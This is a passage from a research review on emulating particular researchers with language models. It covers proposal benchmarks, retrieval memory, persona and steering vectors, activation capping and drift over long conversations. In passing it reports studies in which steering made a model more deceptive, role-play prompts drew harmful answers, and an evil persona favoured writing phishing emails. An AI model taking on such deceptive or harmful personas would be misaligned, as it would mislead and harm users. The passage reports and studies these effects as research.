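Taboo avoidance is the exception. In all 19 models tested, the researcher's own earlier papers raised this score above both controls. The gain over no papers ranged from 0.02 to 0.35 points. No other dimension improved so consistently. Past papers may therefore be better evidence of what a researcher would reject than of what they would propose. A less interesting explanation is that a proposal based on someone's old methods will seldom include a method they have criticised.

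Papers on the new topic helped much more than papers on earlier ones, by an average of 0.33 points per dimension. Gu and colleagues conclude that models fail to extract the patterns of thought that run through a researcher's work. The topic alone could account for much of the difference, because papers on the same topic discuss similar problems and methods. Giving the models another researcher's papers on that topic would have shown how much, but the experiment did not include this condition.

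### Old methods on a new subject

Three doctoral students then rated proposals for 100 papers, one per researcher:

| Model and papers supplied | Unrelated to the researcher | Simple imitation of earlier work | Failed attempt at the researcher's thinking | Successful transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, earlier topics | 11% | 58% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B, new topic | 3% | 35% | 60% | 1% |
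| GPT-5.1, earlier topics | 9% | 51% | 38% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, new topic | 3% | 26% | 67% | 4% |

Gu and colleagues count both middle columns as imitation of past behaviour, which puts at least 89 percent of proposals there in every condition.

One of their examples shows a model simply reusing a researcher's earlier work. The researcher's two earlier papers covered how models handle sentences containing "and" or "or", and automatic grading of short answers. The held-out paper studied whether language models can teach weaker ones. In it, the teacher model predicts where the student will go wrong and explains only the cases in which an explanation should help most. Qwen3, given the two earlier papers, proposed building on the conjunction dataset and reusing that paper's adversarial training and the grading paper's mixture of word-level and sentence-level features. It did not propose a teacher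 that chooses which cases to explain.

A second example is harder to classify. The researcher's earlier papers treated the web as a huge source of free training data, and the new one concerned opinions in tweets. GPT-5.1 suggested using hashtags as free labels for sentiment. That is an old method, but looking for free labels could also be a habit of the researcher's. The real paper instead described the second year of a competition in analysing tweets, with new test sets that included sarcastic ones. Much of its approach followed from the first year's competition, so understanding how the researcher thinks would not have been enough to predict it.

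Cases like this probably explain why the raters agreed only moderately, at 0.43 after correction for chance. They were also judging the thinking of 100 strangers from their publications. The study reports no ratings of the real papers on the same scale, so we can't tell how often the researchers' own work would have counted as successful transfer. If that rate were 30 percent, the models' 0 to 4 percent would look less damning.

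### Rewriting and training

Gu and colleagues also tried to improve the smaller models' results. In their most successful method, the model drafts a proposal, looks up relevant details in the researcher's earlier work, and rewrites the draft to fit a profile of the researcher. For Qwen3 8B, this raised the average score from 3.56 to 3.97. Some rise was to be expected, because the profile has the same five headings as the judge's score sheet. But similarity to the real paper also rose, from 3.33 to 3.64, which suggests that the matching headings don't explain the whole gain. Llama 3.1 improved less on both measures.

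Fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for each researcher changed little. Another approach was to fine-tune one shared model on everybody's papers and use a written profile to identify the researcher. Compared with supplying the researcher's earlier papers, this raised Qwen3 8B's word overlap with the real text from 22.1 to 27.2 on the standard measure but lowered its average across the five dimensions from 3.56 to 2.87.

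The team attributes this to joint training averaging away individual differences. Length may also matter, because a real approach and solution together average about 200 tokens, and a fine-tuned model may learn to be just as brief. GPT-5.1, whose sample proposal runs to several pages, had the lowest word overlap of the four main models and the highest marks from the judge, possibly just because the judge scores detailed proposals higher.

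### Why a model with no history scored 4.18

According to the judge's instructions, a 4 means a proposal captures the core of the researcher's thinking. GPT-5.1 averaged 4.18 without being given the researcher's identity.

The judge compares each proposal with a profile that the team built around the held-out paper, and it also receives the real solution. A proposal close to the real paper can therefore score well however the model arrived at it. Giving the model the paper's background makes this easier, since authors write a background to lead up to their approach. It also means the model doesn't have to notice the problem itself, which is one of the things people want from an emulated researcher.

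The model may also have read the paper during training. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, point out that giving a model only older papers does not rule this out. Another hazard of scoring free text against later work is that a vague prediction can match many papers. On their benchmark, which has models predict a field's next papers, at least one of one small model's five predictions came true 95 percent of the time when it worked from a summary of recent research, compared with 57 percent when it worked from recent abstracts. But in a separate check, models of that family made broader predictions than GPT-4.1 did.

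Introductions are also a poor record of a person's thinking. Researchers write them after the work is done, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that discussion, revision and the conventions of the field shape them. A model could reproduce how someone presents a project without reproducing how they chose it.

Other features of the benchmark probably make the models perform worse than they could. Each model received only two past papers. The standard prompt called the model "a brilliant researcher" but did not name the person, mention that the papers shared an author with the target, or ask the model to think like that author. The benchmark shows that giving a model a couple of old papers is not enough, but it does not test more elaborate emulations, such as one with a full persona prompt and a large archive, which might do better.

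### Choosing the next paper

*MirrorMind* (2025) describes one of these more elaborate systems. The system gives an emulated scientist searchable passages from their papers, summaries of how their interests changed over time, and a graph of their concepts with a description of how they reason. The graph and description go into the system prompt. For each question, the system uses the summaries to find the relevant period of the scientist's career, then searches for passages.

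The accompanying test, Sci-Twin, covers 200 randomly sampled authors from many sciences, with 30 to 60 papers each. Half of its questions ask whether the author has worked on a certain concept. The other half present the author's recent papers and ten short summaries, and ask which summary describes the author's next paper. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The results for these questions were:

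| Memory system | Qwen3 14B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 42.1% |
| Best of three existing systems | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| MirrorMind | 49.3% | 52.4% |

The paper credits the gain to the part of the system that models reasoning style, but it reports no test of the system without that part (an ablation). The searchable passages or the summaries might account for the whole gain. The paper also reports no test with another author's memory, and it does not explain how the team picked the nine wrong summaries. If those came from distant fields, a model would only have to recognise the topic to pick the right one.

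A second test in the same paper uses wrong answers that are harder to rule out. The model sees one paper by a researcher and picks the keywords of that researcher's next paper from ten sets. The nine wrong sets come from articles in the same journal or conference or from works the first paper cites. MirrorMind's gain was about 3 or 4 percentage points on this test, compared with 10 to 12 on the first. On 151 questions, Qwen3 went from 74 correct answers to 80, and GPT-4o-mini from 79 to 83. A simpler memory system did equally well with Qwen3. The two tests differ in other ways, but the smaller gain suggests that much of the improvement on Sci-Twin came from knowing the author's field.

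Multiple choice has an advantage over the free-text benchmark because the correct answer is a fact, so no judge model has to decide whether a proposal resembles the person's thinking. It can show that a system has learned where a person's work is heading. However, the model only has to recognise the next paper, and it could do that without being able to write any of the paper's argument. Someone who read the papers on conjunctions and short answers might pick "teaching weaker models" from a list without knowing how the researcher would approach it. A person's next paper also depends on grants, students and co-authors, so even a perfect copy of the person's judgment would get some questions wrong. A more informative test would offer ten approaches to the same problem, all rewritten in the same style, and ask which one is the researcher's.

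### Direction, approach and taste

Across whole fields, too, models match researchers' choice of problems better than their choice of approach. For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature published up to the end of 2025, then compared them with papers from 2026. The ideas in the proposals matched the new papers only 18 percent as well as those papers matched one another. The proposals shared problems and motivations with the papers far more often than concrete approaches and research plans. When experts compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which, the proposals fell furthest behind in expected success and least in presentation. Given this difficulty in matching the approaches of a whole field, it is not surprising that models seldom arrive at the approach a particular person would take.

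Published papers may simply be the wrong material for learning someone's taste. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, used ratings instead. Two doctoral researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas, and the team trained a separate model on each person's ratings. The models then predicted which of two ideas a researcher would prefer, on requests left out of the training:

| Whose preferences | Trained on own ratings | Trained on the other person's ratings |
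|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 76.6% | 74.7% |
| Second researcher | 80.0% | 74.6% |

These tests of fidelity show that a model can learn to predict a researcher's judgments of unfamiliar ideas. But most of the improvement over guessing, which would score 50 percent, came from the other person's ratings, and only 2 to 5 percentage points were specific to the individual. Producing ideas was harder to evaluate. The two researchers preferred ideas from their own tailored model to GPT-4.1's in 36 of 60 comparisons, too few to rule out chance.

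### When the question lies outside the corpus

In all these experiments, a fresh model answered single questions, so none of them measures drift. They still matter for long use, because if two old papers barely improve the first answer to a new problem, retrieving them again after a hundred rounds is unlikely to do more than undo drift.

On an unfamiliar problem, retrieval can still supply the researcher's stated positions, their vocabulary and, perhaps most usefully, the approaches they have argued against. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a builder could favour passages where the researcher explains why they abandoned or criticised something, and leave out descriptions of old methods, which the model seems prone to copy.

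It would also help to ask a model without the corpus the same question. If the emulation's answer differs only in methods and terms borrowed from the researcher's old papers, the corpus has probably added little of the researcher's judgment.

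## Steering a model's activations toward a persona

Steering changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes from the text, rather than adding text to the context as re-insertion and retrieval do. It therefore takes up no space in the context window, but it works only on models whose internals the builder can access.

### Layers and directions

A language model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds an update to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and token is called an activation. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's activation. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that Tam (2026) studied in *The Amplifying Mirror*, has 32 layers, and each activation consists of 4,096 numbers.

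Those numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Many traits seem to correspond to directions in this space. For example, when a model gives a flattering answer, its activations lie further along one direction than when it gives a blunt answer. If v is a vector of length 1 in one of these directions, the projection ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far along it the activation h lies.

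To build a persona vector, a researcher asks the model the same questions with and without the persona, averages the activations over each set of answers, and subtracts:

v = (mean activation with the persona) − (mean activation without it).

To apply it, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations while the model generates text:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. Suppose activations had only three numbers, with averages of (4, 1, 2) with the persona and (2, 1, 3) without it. Then v is (2, 0, −1), and steering with α = 0.5 changes an activation of (1, 5, 4) to (2, 5, 3.5).

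*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) uses this method with answers that fit a persona and answers that do not. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automatic procedure can extract such a vector from a written description of a trait alone. The choice of layer also matters. Tam intervened at layer 18 of 32, where the relevant direction had become stable and enough layers remained to process the change.

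### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 275 roles, including gamers, consultants, oracles and ghosts. For each role, they had a model answer 240 questions under each of five system prompts, which produced 1,200 answers. They used a judge model to remove answers that were out of character, then averaged the activations over the rest to get the role's vector. They did this with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

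In all three models, the role vectors differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant lay almost at the consultants' end of this direction, and somewhere in the middle of the other main directions.

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the role vectors. A model's position on this axis shows how close it is to its default persona, but not which other persona it has taken on. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, although the demon gives more harmful answers. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale and does not assume it is the one true direction for the Assistant.

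To keep a model near its default persona, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping. With v as the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ as the minimum, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

If τ is 5 and an activation's projection is 2, the minimum of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the rule adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and the activation stays the same. Capping therefore changes only activations whose projection is below τ, whereas ordinary steering pushes every activation.

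The team set τ close to the default Assistant's average position and capped activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested the method on prompts that tell a model to play a character who would agree to a harmful request. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent, while scores for instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same. The team had chosen the setting using these same tests, so the effect on new prompts might be smaller.

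### What moves a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues also ran conversations of up to 15 turns between the models and simulated users. The models stayed near the Assistant when helping with code or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation (R²) in the model's position during its next reply, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Position therefore seems to depend mainly on what the user has just asked, although that in turn depends on the conversation so far. If each message instead moved the model a step from its previous position, the messages should have predicted the movement much better.

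This could be a problem for an emulated researcher, because requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits keep a model near the Assistant. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker of insider information. After several requests for practical explanations, its activations returned to the Assistant's range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. This is good for safety, but the same shift toward the Assistant may explain why the characters in the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues faded faster when users gave them ordinary tasks.

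### A different direction for a different persona

Capping activations along the Assistant Axis would strengthen the model's tendency to act as its default Assistant, which an emulation's anchor has to resist. Steering away from the Assistant does not solve the problem, because it doesn't specify whom the model should become. When Lu and colleagues asked Qwen to be an economist and then asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. Steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo, and when asked to be a debugger, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

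The 50 roles that Lu and colleagues chose from the Assistant end of the axis included researchers, lawyers and debuggers. An emulated researcher could therefore lose most of what makes the person distinctive while barely moving along the axis, so a builder could not rely on the axis to detect the loss.

Steering an emulation requires a direction from the default persona to a particular person. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses such vectors for roles, subtracting the default Assistant's average activation from the role's average and scaling the result to length 1. A builder could replace the role with a person and apply the capping rule along the resulting vector, though Lu and colleagues did not try this.

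### Vectors from a person's writing

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, built vectors from people's own texts. Their method, StyleVector, starts with pairs of inputs and responses, such as news articles and the headlines that one journalist gave them. A general model writes its own headline for each article. If xᵢ is an article, yᵢ the journalist's headline and ŷᵢ the model's, the journalist's vector is

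s = (1/n) · Σ [ h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, ŷᵢ) ], summed over the n articles,

where h is the activation at the last token. Both headlines concern the same article, so the subtraction should remove most of the topic and leave the journalist's manner. One user often wrote headlines with colons and the words "tips for." For an article on internet safety, the unsteered model wrote "Set boundaries and rules for internet use." With the user's vector, it wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents."

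Three later methods try to remove more of what is not specific to the person. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, first select the words that seem to reflect the person's preferences. For each token in a past text, they compute

Δ = log p(token | the person's other texts) − log p(token | no other texts),

with the task given in both cases. If the other texts raise a word's probability from 0.02 to 0.20, Δ is log 10, or about 2.3. SteerX keeps the tokens with high values, has a model turn them into a fluent description, and builds the steering vector from that. This should remove stock phrases. But like *mimeo*'s ranking of ideas, it favours what the person often repeats, so it may also remove a recent change of mind.

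*From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents GLASS, which combines two vectors. The first is an average over all the person's texts, computed with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. The second is specific to a kind of task and contrasts the person's real response, preceded by examples of their writing, with a response the model generates after seeing examples of other people's writing. The team argues that vectors from earlier methods keep traces of the topics people wrote about, which could make a model imitate the subject of a text as well as its style.

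In *Fleet Pilot*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe FleetPilot, a system that processes a person's past question and answer twice, once after other material from that person's history and once after material from other people's. It stores the difference between the two sets of activations over the answer. For a new question, it averages the stored differences from the most similar past cases, so the resulting vector varies with the question. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the topic, length or factual content of the surrounding material may also affect these differences.

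The methods differ little in what they measure:

| Method | Data about the person | Scored on |
|---|---|---|
| StyleVector | Past responses and the inputs that prompted them | Word overlap with the person's text |
| SteerX | The same | Personalised writing |
| GLASS | Five past texts, plus other people's | Word overlap and a judge model's ratings |
| FleetPilot | On average 12 to 118 past items, plus other people's | Word overlap and choice of web functions |

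Word overlap is weak evidence about opinions, as it was for the volunteer's messages, because an abstract can share most of its words with the original and still reach the opposite conclusion. StyleVector barely improved even word overlap for scientific abstracts, raising the score from 0.2056 to 0.2060, but it raised the score for paper titles from 0.109 to 0.137.

FleetPilot's test with web functions comes closer to measuring decisions. The model had to infer what a user wanted and choose the right function and settings. It was right 85.7 percent of the time, compared with 84.2 percent for the best version that used only examples from the user's history in the prompt. FleetPilot also puts past examples in the prompt, so steering improved accuracy by a small amount at most. None of the four methods was tested on whether the person would agree with the model's opinions.

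### A vector for opinions

Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, did test opinions. They trained one network to summarise a person's survey answers as 32 numbers and another to turn those numbers into a vector, which they added to Llama 3 8B's activations at layer 10. The training data came from 3,956 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey. The system then received about 130 answers from each of 848 other respondents and predicted the answers the team had held back.

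Steering was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than putting the same answers in the prompt, but the two methods were about equally accurate on questions that divided the respondents. As a control, the team also gave the model another respondent's vector. The advantage of using the right person's information was about the same for steering and prompting on this survey. On a second survey, about beliefs and opinions, the advantage was about twice as large for steering as for prompting.

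The steering vectors differed most in religious traditionalism. On this dimension, the steered model's answers placed new respondents close to their real positions, with a correlation of 0.73. On the second survey, the main dimension was whether people see the world as safe or dangerous, and the correlation was 0.59. Without steering, the model gave every respondent the same position.

These results show that a vector can encode some of a person's opinions, but probably only in broad terms. Answers to eight well-chosen questions out of 131 gave about 94 percent of the improvement from the full set, whereas a researcher's judgment of a proposal may depend on much more specific beliefs. Steering also lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on the second survey when the person held the majority view, which suggests that it sometimes exaggerated how unusual people were. The networks learned from thousands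 of people who had answered similar questions, and comparable data on judgments about research would be hard to collect.

### Marie Curie and the pirate

The most direct evidence about named people comes from Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, who compared ways of producing 50 behaviours. The public figures included Marie Curie, Albert Einstein, Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking. For each behaviour, Bas and Novak wrote five prompts that should produce it and five that should not, combined them with 20 questions, and computed a vector at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 then scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they showed the behaviour:

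| Type of behaviour | Prompted | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Archetypes, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures | 89.1 | 51.4 |

The paper lists fine-tuning as a third method but gives no scores for it.

Steering did slightly better than a prompt at making the model more extroverted or more deceptive, but much worse at making it act like Marie Curie. Bas and Novak conclude that steering changes a model's dispositions but cannot supply the facts that make up an identity. For example, a steering vector may make the model sound more like a physicist without making it recall what Curie discovered.

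The steered answers were also less relevant to the question, averaging 44.0 compared with about 80 for prompting, and less coherent, averaging 49.3 compared with about 88. As the steering strength increased, the behaviour became more pronounced and then less so, while relevance and coherence kept falling. The averages cover all trials, so they may include some in which the steering was too strong. The researchers tried only one layer of a small model, and they warn that the judge may have preferred caricatures to subtle portrayals.

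In an emulation, the persona prompt or retrieved text could supply the facts, and the vector would only have to maintain the disposition. The vector may have no effect, though, while the prompt still works. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), steering changed a model's answers to a personality questionnaire, but not when the system prompt described an extrovert. A vector might become useful later, when the prompt has lost influence, if steering itself keeps working over many turns.

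### The person or the type

The contents of a persona vector depend partly on its source. If a builder tells a model to act as a certain researcher and makes a vector from the resulting activations, that vector can only restore the model's existing impression of the researcher, including any mistakes. A vector built from texts the model hasn't seen can add evidence, though averaging those texts into one direction discards most of their detail.

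Tam's experiment shows that steering can easily produce a generic partisan instead of a particular person. Using 190,491 posts by members of the US Congress, Tam trained a classifier to find the direction that separates Republicans from Democrats. When steered left, Llama continued the phrase "Medicare for All would" by calling the policy more equitable and effective. When steered right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed a criticism containing an invented number to Mo Brooks, a real Republican congressman. Tam could find no source for the statement.

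That direction came from many politicians, so it was likely to represent a party. But a vector built from one politician's posts might also consist largely of that direction. Such a vector would improve word overlap and make the emulation's answers more consistent, but the answers would still be wrong wherever the politician disagrees with the party.

The way models represent personality makes this more likely. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared a model's directions for personality traits with crowdsourced impressions of people's personalities. The two matched closely, and the model's main dimensions corresponded to warmth and competence, which psychologists have long found in how people judge each other. A vector made from such directions would describe how someone comes across to others, which may be quite different from how they reach decisions.

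There is also evidence that personas affect more than manner. In an experiment described in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Gilg and colleagues found a direction that tracks how strongly a model prefers a task. In the default Assistant, it was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but in an evil persona it was strongly active for phishing. A persona can therefore change what a model represents as desirable, and steering toward a person might in principle do the same. But models learn the "evil" type well in training, whereas few researchers have written enough for a model to learn their preferences in such depth.

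A single vector also applies the same push to every question. Suppose a researcher distrusts benchmarks but is optimistic about interpretability, the study of how models work internally. A vector that makes the emulation more sceptical could improve its answers about benchmarks but worsen those about interpretability. Choosing vectors to suit the question, as FleetPilot does, might help if the researcher has written about both topics.

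The comparison with a colleague's material, suggested earlier for inserted text, can also be made with vectors. A builder could average the vectors of several colleagues, subtract that average from the researcher's vector, and test whether the remainder still helps anchor the emulation. If only the average helped, the useful part of the researcher's vector would represent a typical member of the field rather than the researcher.

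## Whether steering holds over a long conversation

A persona prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention as a conversation grows. With a steering vector, the builder adds the vector to the activations at every token, with the same strength in the hundredth reply as in the first. If the prompt's shrinking share of attention causes drift, a steered persona should last longer than a prompted one.

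The argument assumes that the rest of the activation stays where it was. Let cₖ be the position along the persona vector that the context alone would produce in round k, and let α be the size of the push. The steered position is

pₖ = cₖ + α.

Suppose cₖ falls from 4 to 1 over a hundred rounds and α is 3. The steered position then falls from 7 to 4, as far as the unsteered one, so a constant push raises the starting level but does not slow the decline. cₖ is likely to change because replies in the default voice accumulate as examples, and because Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depends heavily on the user's latest message.

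*DIAL* (2026) tested the argument by trying to get Gemma 2 9B to work a concept, such as superhero stories, into its answers to ten requests in one conversation. Either the first message told the model to do this, or a small trained network steered every token toward the concept. Judge models scored how well each reply expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. With the prompt, the score fell from 1.44 in the first turn to 0.20 in the tenth, close to the 0.16 of a model given no instruction. With steering, it fell from 1.55 to 0.69.

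The effect of steering lasted longer than that of a single instruction, but it fell by more than half in ten turns. Repeating the instruction in every message worked better, scoring 1.27 in the tenth turn, and combining repetition with steering scored 1.62.

The team had trained the steering network only on single requests. When they trained another version with up to four unrelated earlier turns before half the examples, most of the decline disappeared. So some of the decline came from applying steering calibrated on short contexts to long ones. Builders usually compute persona vectors from single answers too, so these vectors may have the same weakness.

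### Thirty turns in a role

*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) studied six occupational roles, including cashier, athlete, corporate lawyer and professor of corporate law. For each role, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B answered the same 90 questions, 15 of them from the role's own field. The team computed each role's vector by subtracting the default model's activations on those questions from the activations in that role.

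Each role's vector was built 30 times from separate sets of answers. Every resulting vector was closer to the average for its own role than to that of any other. Even the vectors for the lawyer and the law professor, who know much the same law, were about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 degrees in Llama.

A single answer counted as a success if it was coherent and a judge model gave it full marks for the role. At one setting, Qwen succeeded 9.3 percent of the time with no role, 32.0 percent with the vector and about 35 percent with a role prompt. Adding a weak vector to the role prompt raised the success rate by 5.0 to 7.8 percentage points in every setting where the text stayed coherent.

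The team then ran 18 conversations of 30 turns for each condition. The average role scores, out of 3, were:

| Model | Condition | Turns 1–5 | Turns 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 |
| Qwen | Vector | 2.42 | 2.32 |
| Qwen | Prompt and vector | 2.62 | 2.21 |
| Llama | Prompt | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Llama | Vector | 2.16 | 2.03 |
| Llama | Prompt and vector | 2.44 | 2.24 |

In Qwen, the combination of steering and the prompt started highest, declined significantly faster than the prompt alone and ended at about the same level. If the two effects simply added, as in the sum above, constant steering would have kept the combination ahead by a constant amount, so the effect of steering must have weakened.

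Qwen's score declined a little more slowly with the vector alone than with the prompt, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.071). In the last five turns, the vector's success rate was 13.3 points higher than the prompt's. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues treat this lead as suggestive because they chose those turns after seeing the first results. Llama's score also declined more slowly with the vector alone, but only 11.1 percent of its first replies succeeded with the vector, compared with 44.4 percent with the prompt, so the vector's score had less room to fall.

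The experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Eighteen conversations is a small sample, and the prompted role in Qwen lost only 0.18 points over 30 turns, which left little decline for steering to prevent.

### A clear direction with little effect

Llama's vectors passed nearly all the same internal checks as Qwen's, with the cashier as the main exception. But steering raised Llama's success rate by only 7.0 points when the model always chose the most probable token, and by no detectable amount when it sampled more freely. None of the 103 other combinations of layer and strength the team tried raised the average role score above the unsteered model's.

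To check their method, the team built a vector for answering in French. At the best strength, it produced clean, coherent French in 76.7 percent of Qwen's answers. In Llama it changed the language but made the text incoherent at every strength. The fault was therefore not specific to roles, though the team did not find its cause. *ContextEcho*'s attempt to restore a default persona by steering also showed that activations can look right without producing the right behaviour.

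Another result is relevant to the earlier suggestion of subtracting colleagues' average vector from a researcher's. In Qwen, the direction common to all six roles made up 36 to 76 percent of each vector's squared length, but steering with it alone raised success by only 4.4 points. The role-specific remainder raised it by 16.9 points, and the whole vector by 22.8. Most of the gain came from what distinguished the roles, but a cashier and a lawyer differ much more than two researchers in the same field, so less might remain after subtracting the colleagues' average.

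### Twenty turns on a topic

A more favourable result comes from Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. Their method filters a steering vector to remove whatever the target concept shares with other concepts. It has three steps:

1. Let μₜ be the average activation for the target concept and μ_G the average over all the concepts' averages. The unfiltered vector is δ = μₜ − μ_G.
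2. For each concept c, compute a matrix S_c that describes how its activations scatter around μ_G. Then compute A = Sₜ − r · (average of S_c over the other concepts), where r sets how strongly to penalise shared variation. The leading eigenvectors of A are the directions in which the target scatters a lot and the others scatter little.
3. Keep only the part of δ that lies along those directions. If W is a matrix with the eigenvectors as columns, the steering vector is v = WWᵀδ.

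For example, let δ be (3, 4), and suppose the second coordinate reflects a topic that many concepts share. If the filter keeps only the first coordinate, v is (3, 0). The subspace is used only to filter the vector, and the model still receives the same direction at every token.

The team also built vectors from sets of examples in which about 90 percent came from one group of topics. Compared with balanced examples, these lowered the unfiltered vector's score by 46 percent and the filtered vector's by 12 percent. A researcher's writings are often just as lopsided. A builder could use colleagues' writings as the other "concepts" and filter out what the field has in common, though the team did not test this.

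For the long conversations, Xenos and colleagues used Qwen3 8B and five concepts, such as islands and negative criticism of art. Each method produced 30 conversations of 20 turns. A judge rated every reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and a reply passed if it scored at least 1 on both. The table compares the first three turns with the last three:

| Method | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
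|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered vector | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Standard vector | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |

The prompted model kept writing well but gradually left out the concept, while the model with the filtered vector kept the concept but wrote somewhat worse. The standard vector, a plain difference between averages, made the model get stuck repeating itself. It had already made a third of the early replies disfluent, so the steering may have been too strong from the start.

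The filtered vector's final nine-point lead over the prompt is also uncertain. It is based on 90 replies per method, and even if the replies were all independent, a gap of that size would arise by chance about 16 percent of the time.

### Why the two results can both hold

The two studies measured different things. In one, a reply counted as being about islands if it mentioned an island, even awkwardly. In the other, a reply had to sound like a corporate lawyer, which means treating each question as that lawyer would. Constant steering can make certain words more likely in every reply, but it is less suited to producing a judgment that changes with the question. Emulating a researcher is much more like the lawyer task than the island task.

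Sampedro Mazon and colleagues steered their long conversations with the whole role vector, including the large part common to all six roles, whereas Xenos and colleagues filtered their vectors. Steering might last longer with a filtered role vector, but neither study tried one.

The two studies' results are also closer than their headline findings suggest. Late in a conversation with a Qwen model, steering alone did somewhat better than a prompt in both studies, but the evidence for this was weak. Neither study compared steering with a prompt repeated in every message, which did better than steering alone in *DIAL*.

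### Repetition under a constant push

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) measured repetition directly in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them toward honesty or compassion. The honesty conversations lasted 5 turns and the compassion conversations lasted 10.

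They compared a uniform push with two methods that, like activation capping, change only tokens whose projection ρ is below a threshold m. The first method moves the projection to a fixed target. The second adds 2α(m − ρ) to it, so projections further below the threshold get a larger correction. If m is 4 and α is 1, the second method raises a projection of 1 to 7 and a projection of 3.5 to 4.5, and leaves a projection of 6 unchanged.

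All three methods kept the models honest or compassionate throughout, but the uniform push produced the most repetition and the proportional correction the least. Herbster and colleagues counted how many sentences closely resembled one from an earlier turn, and how many four-word sequences had appeared before. Both counts rise in any long conversation, so they compared them with the counts from unsteered conversations. The share of four-word sequences repeated within a single reply in Llama's compassion conversations rose from about 4 to 18 percent under the uniform push and stayed level under the proportional correction.

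A plausible explanation is that the uniform push favours the same words whatever the question. Once those words are in the context, the model becomes even more likely to repeat them, because it tends to continue as it began. The push also continues when the reply already shows plenty of the trait. Xenos and colleagues suggest that conversations longer than 20 turns may need a push that weakens over time.

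Repetition of this kind can look like consistency, because a judge that rates one reply at a time will find the trait in each, and a reply that repeats an earlier one cannot contradict it. In the 20-turn test, the concept score for the standard vector barely changed, from 51 to 50 percent, even though the text deteriorated badly.

Even fluent repetition can make an emulation less faithful. Suppose a researcher would object to the choice of benchmark in 8 of 20 proposals. A steered emulation that makes this objection to all 20, both at the start and after a hundred rounds, is perfectly consistent with itself but matches the researcher on only 8. A default persona that never raised the objection would match on 12. People also repeat themselves, so an emulation should return to a point as often as the original person does, which a builder could estimate from interviews or reviews.

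Even a method that steers only below a threshold can steer ordinary text unnecessarily. In Llama, honesty steering with the fixed target lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 82.2 to 65.8 percent, because many neutral tokens fell below the honesty threshold. The proportional correction lowered it only to 78.9 percent. An emulated researcher spends much of its time on technical text, so a builder would need to check how such text scores before setting a threshold.

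The effect also depends on which tokens are pushed. A uniform push on every token, including the prompt, raised Llama's honesty in single answers from 24 to 75 out of 100, but pushing only the reply raised it to 38. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues steered only the replies, which may partly explain their weak result.

### No comparison with a living person

No study found so far has steered an emulation of a real person over many turns and compared its answers with that person's. Zhang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues built vectors from real people's writing but tested them only on single pieces of text. The studies that used long conversations steered toward occupations, topics and general traits, so they had no real person's answers to compare with.

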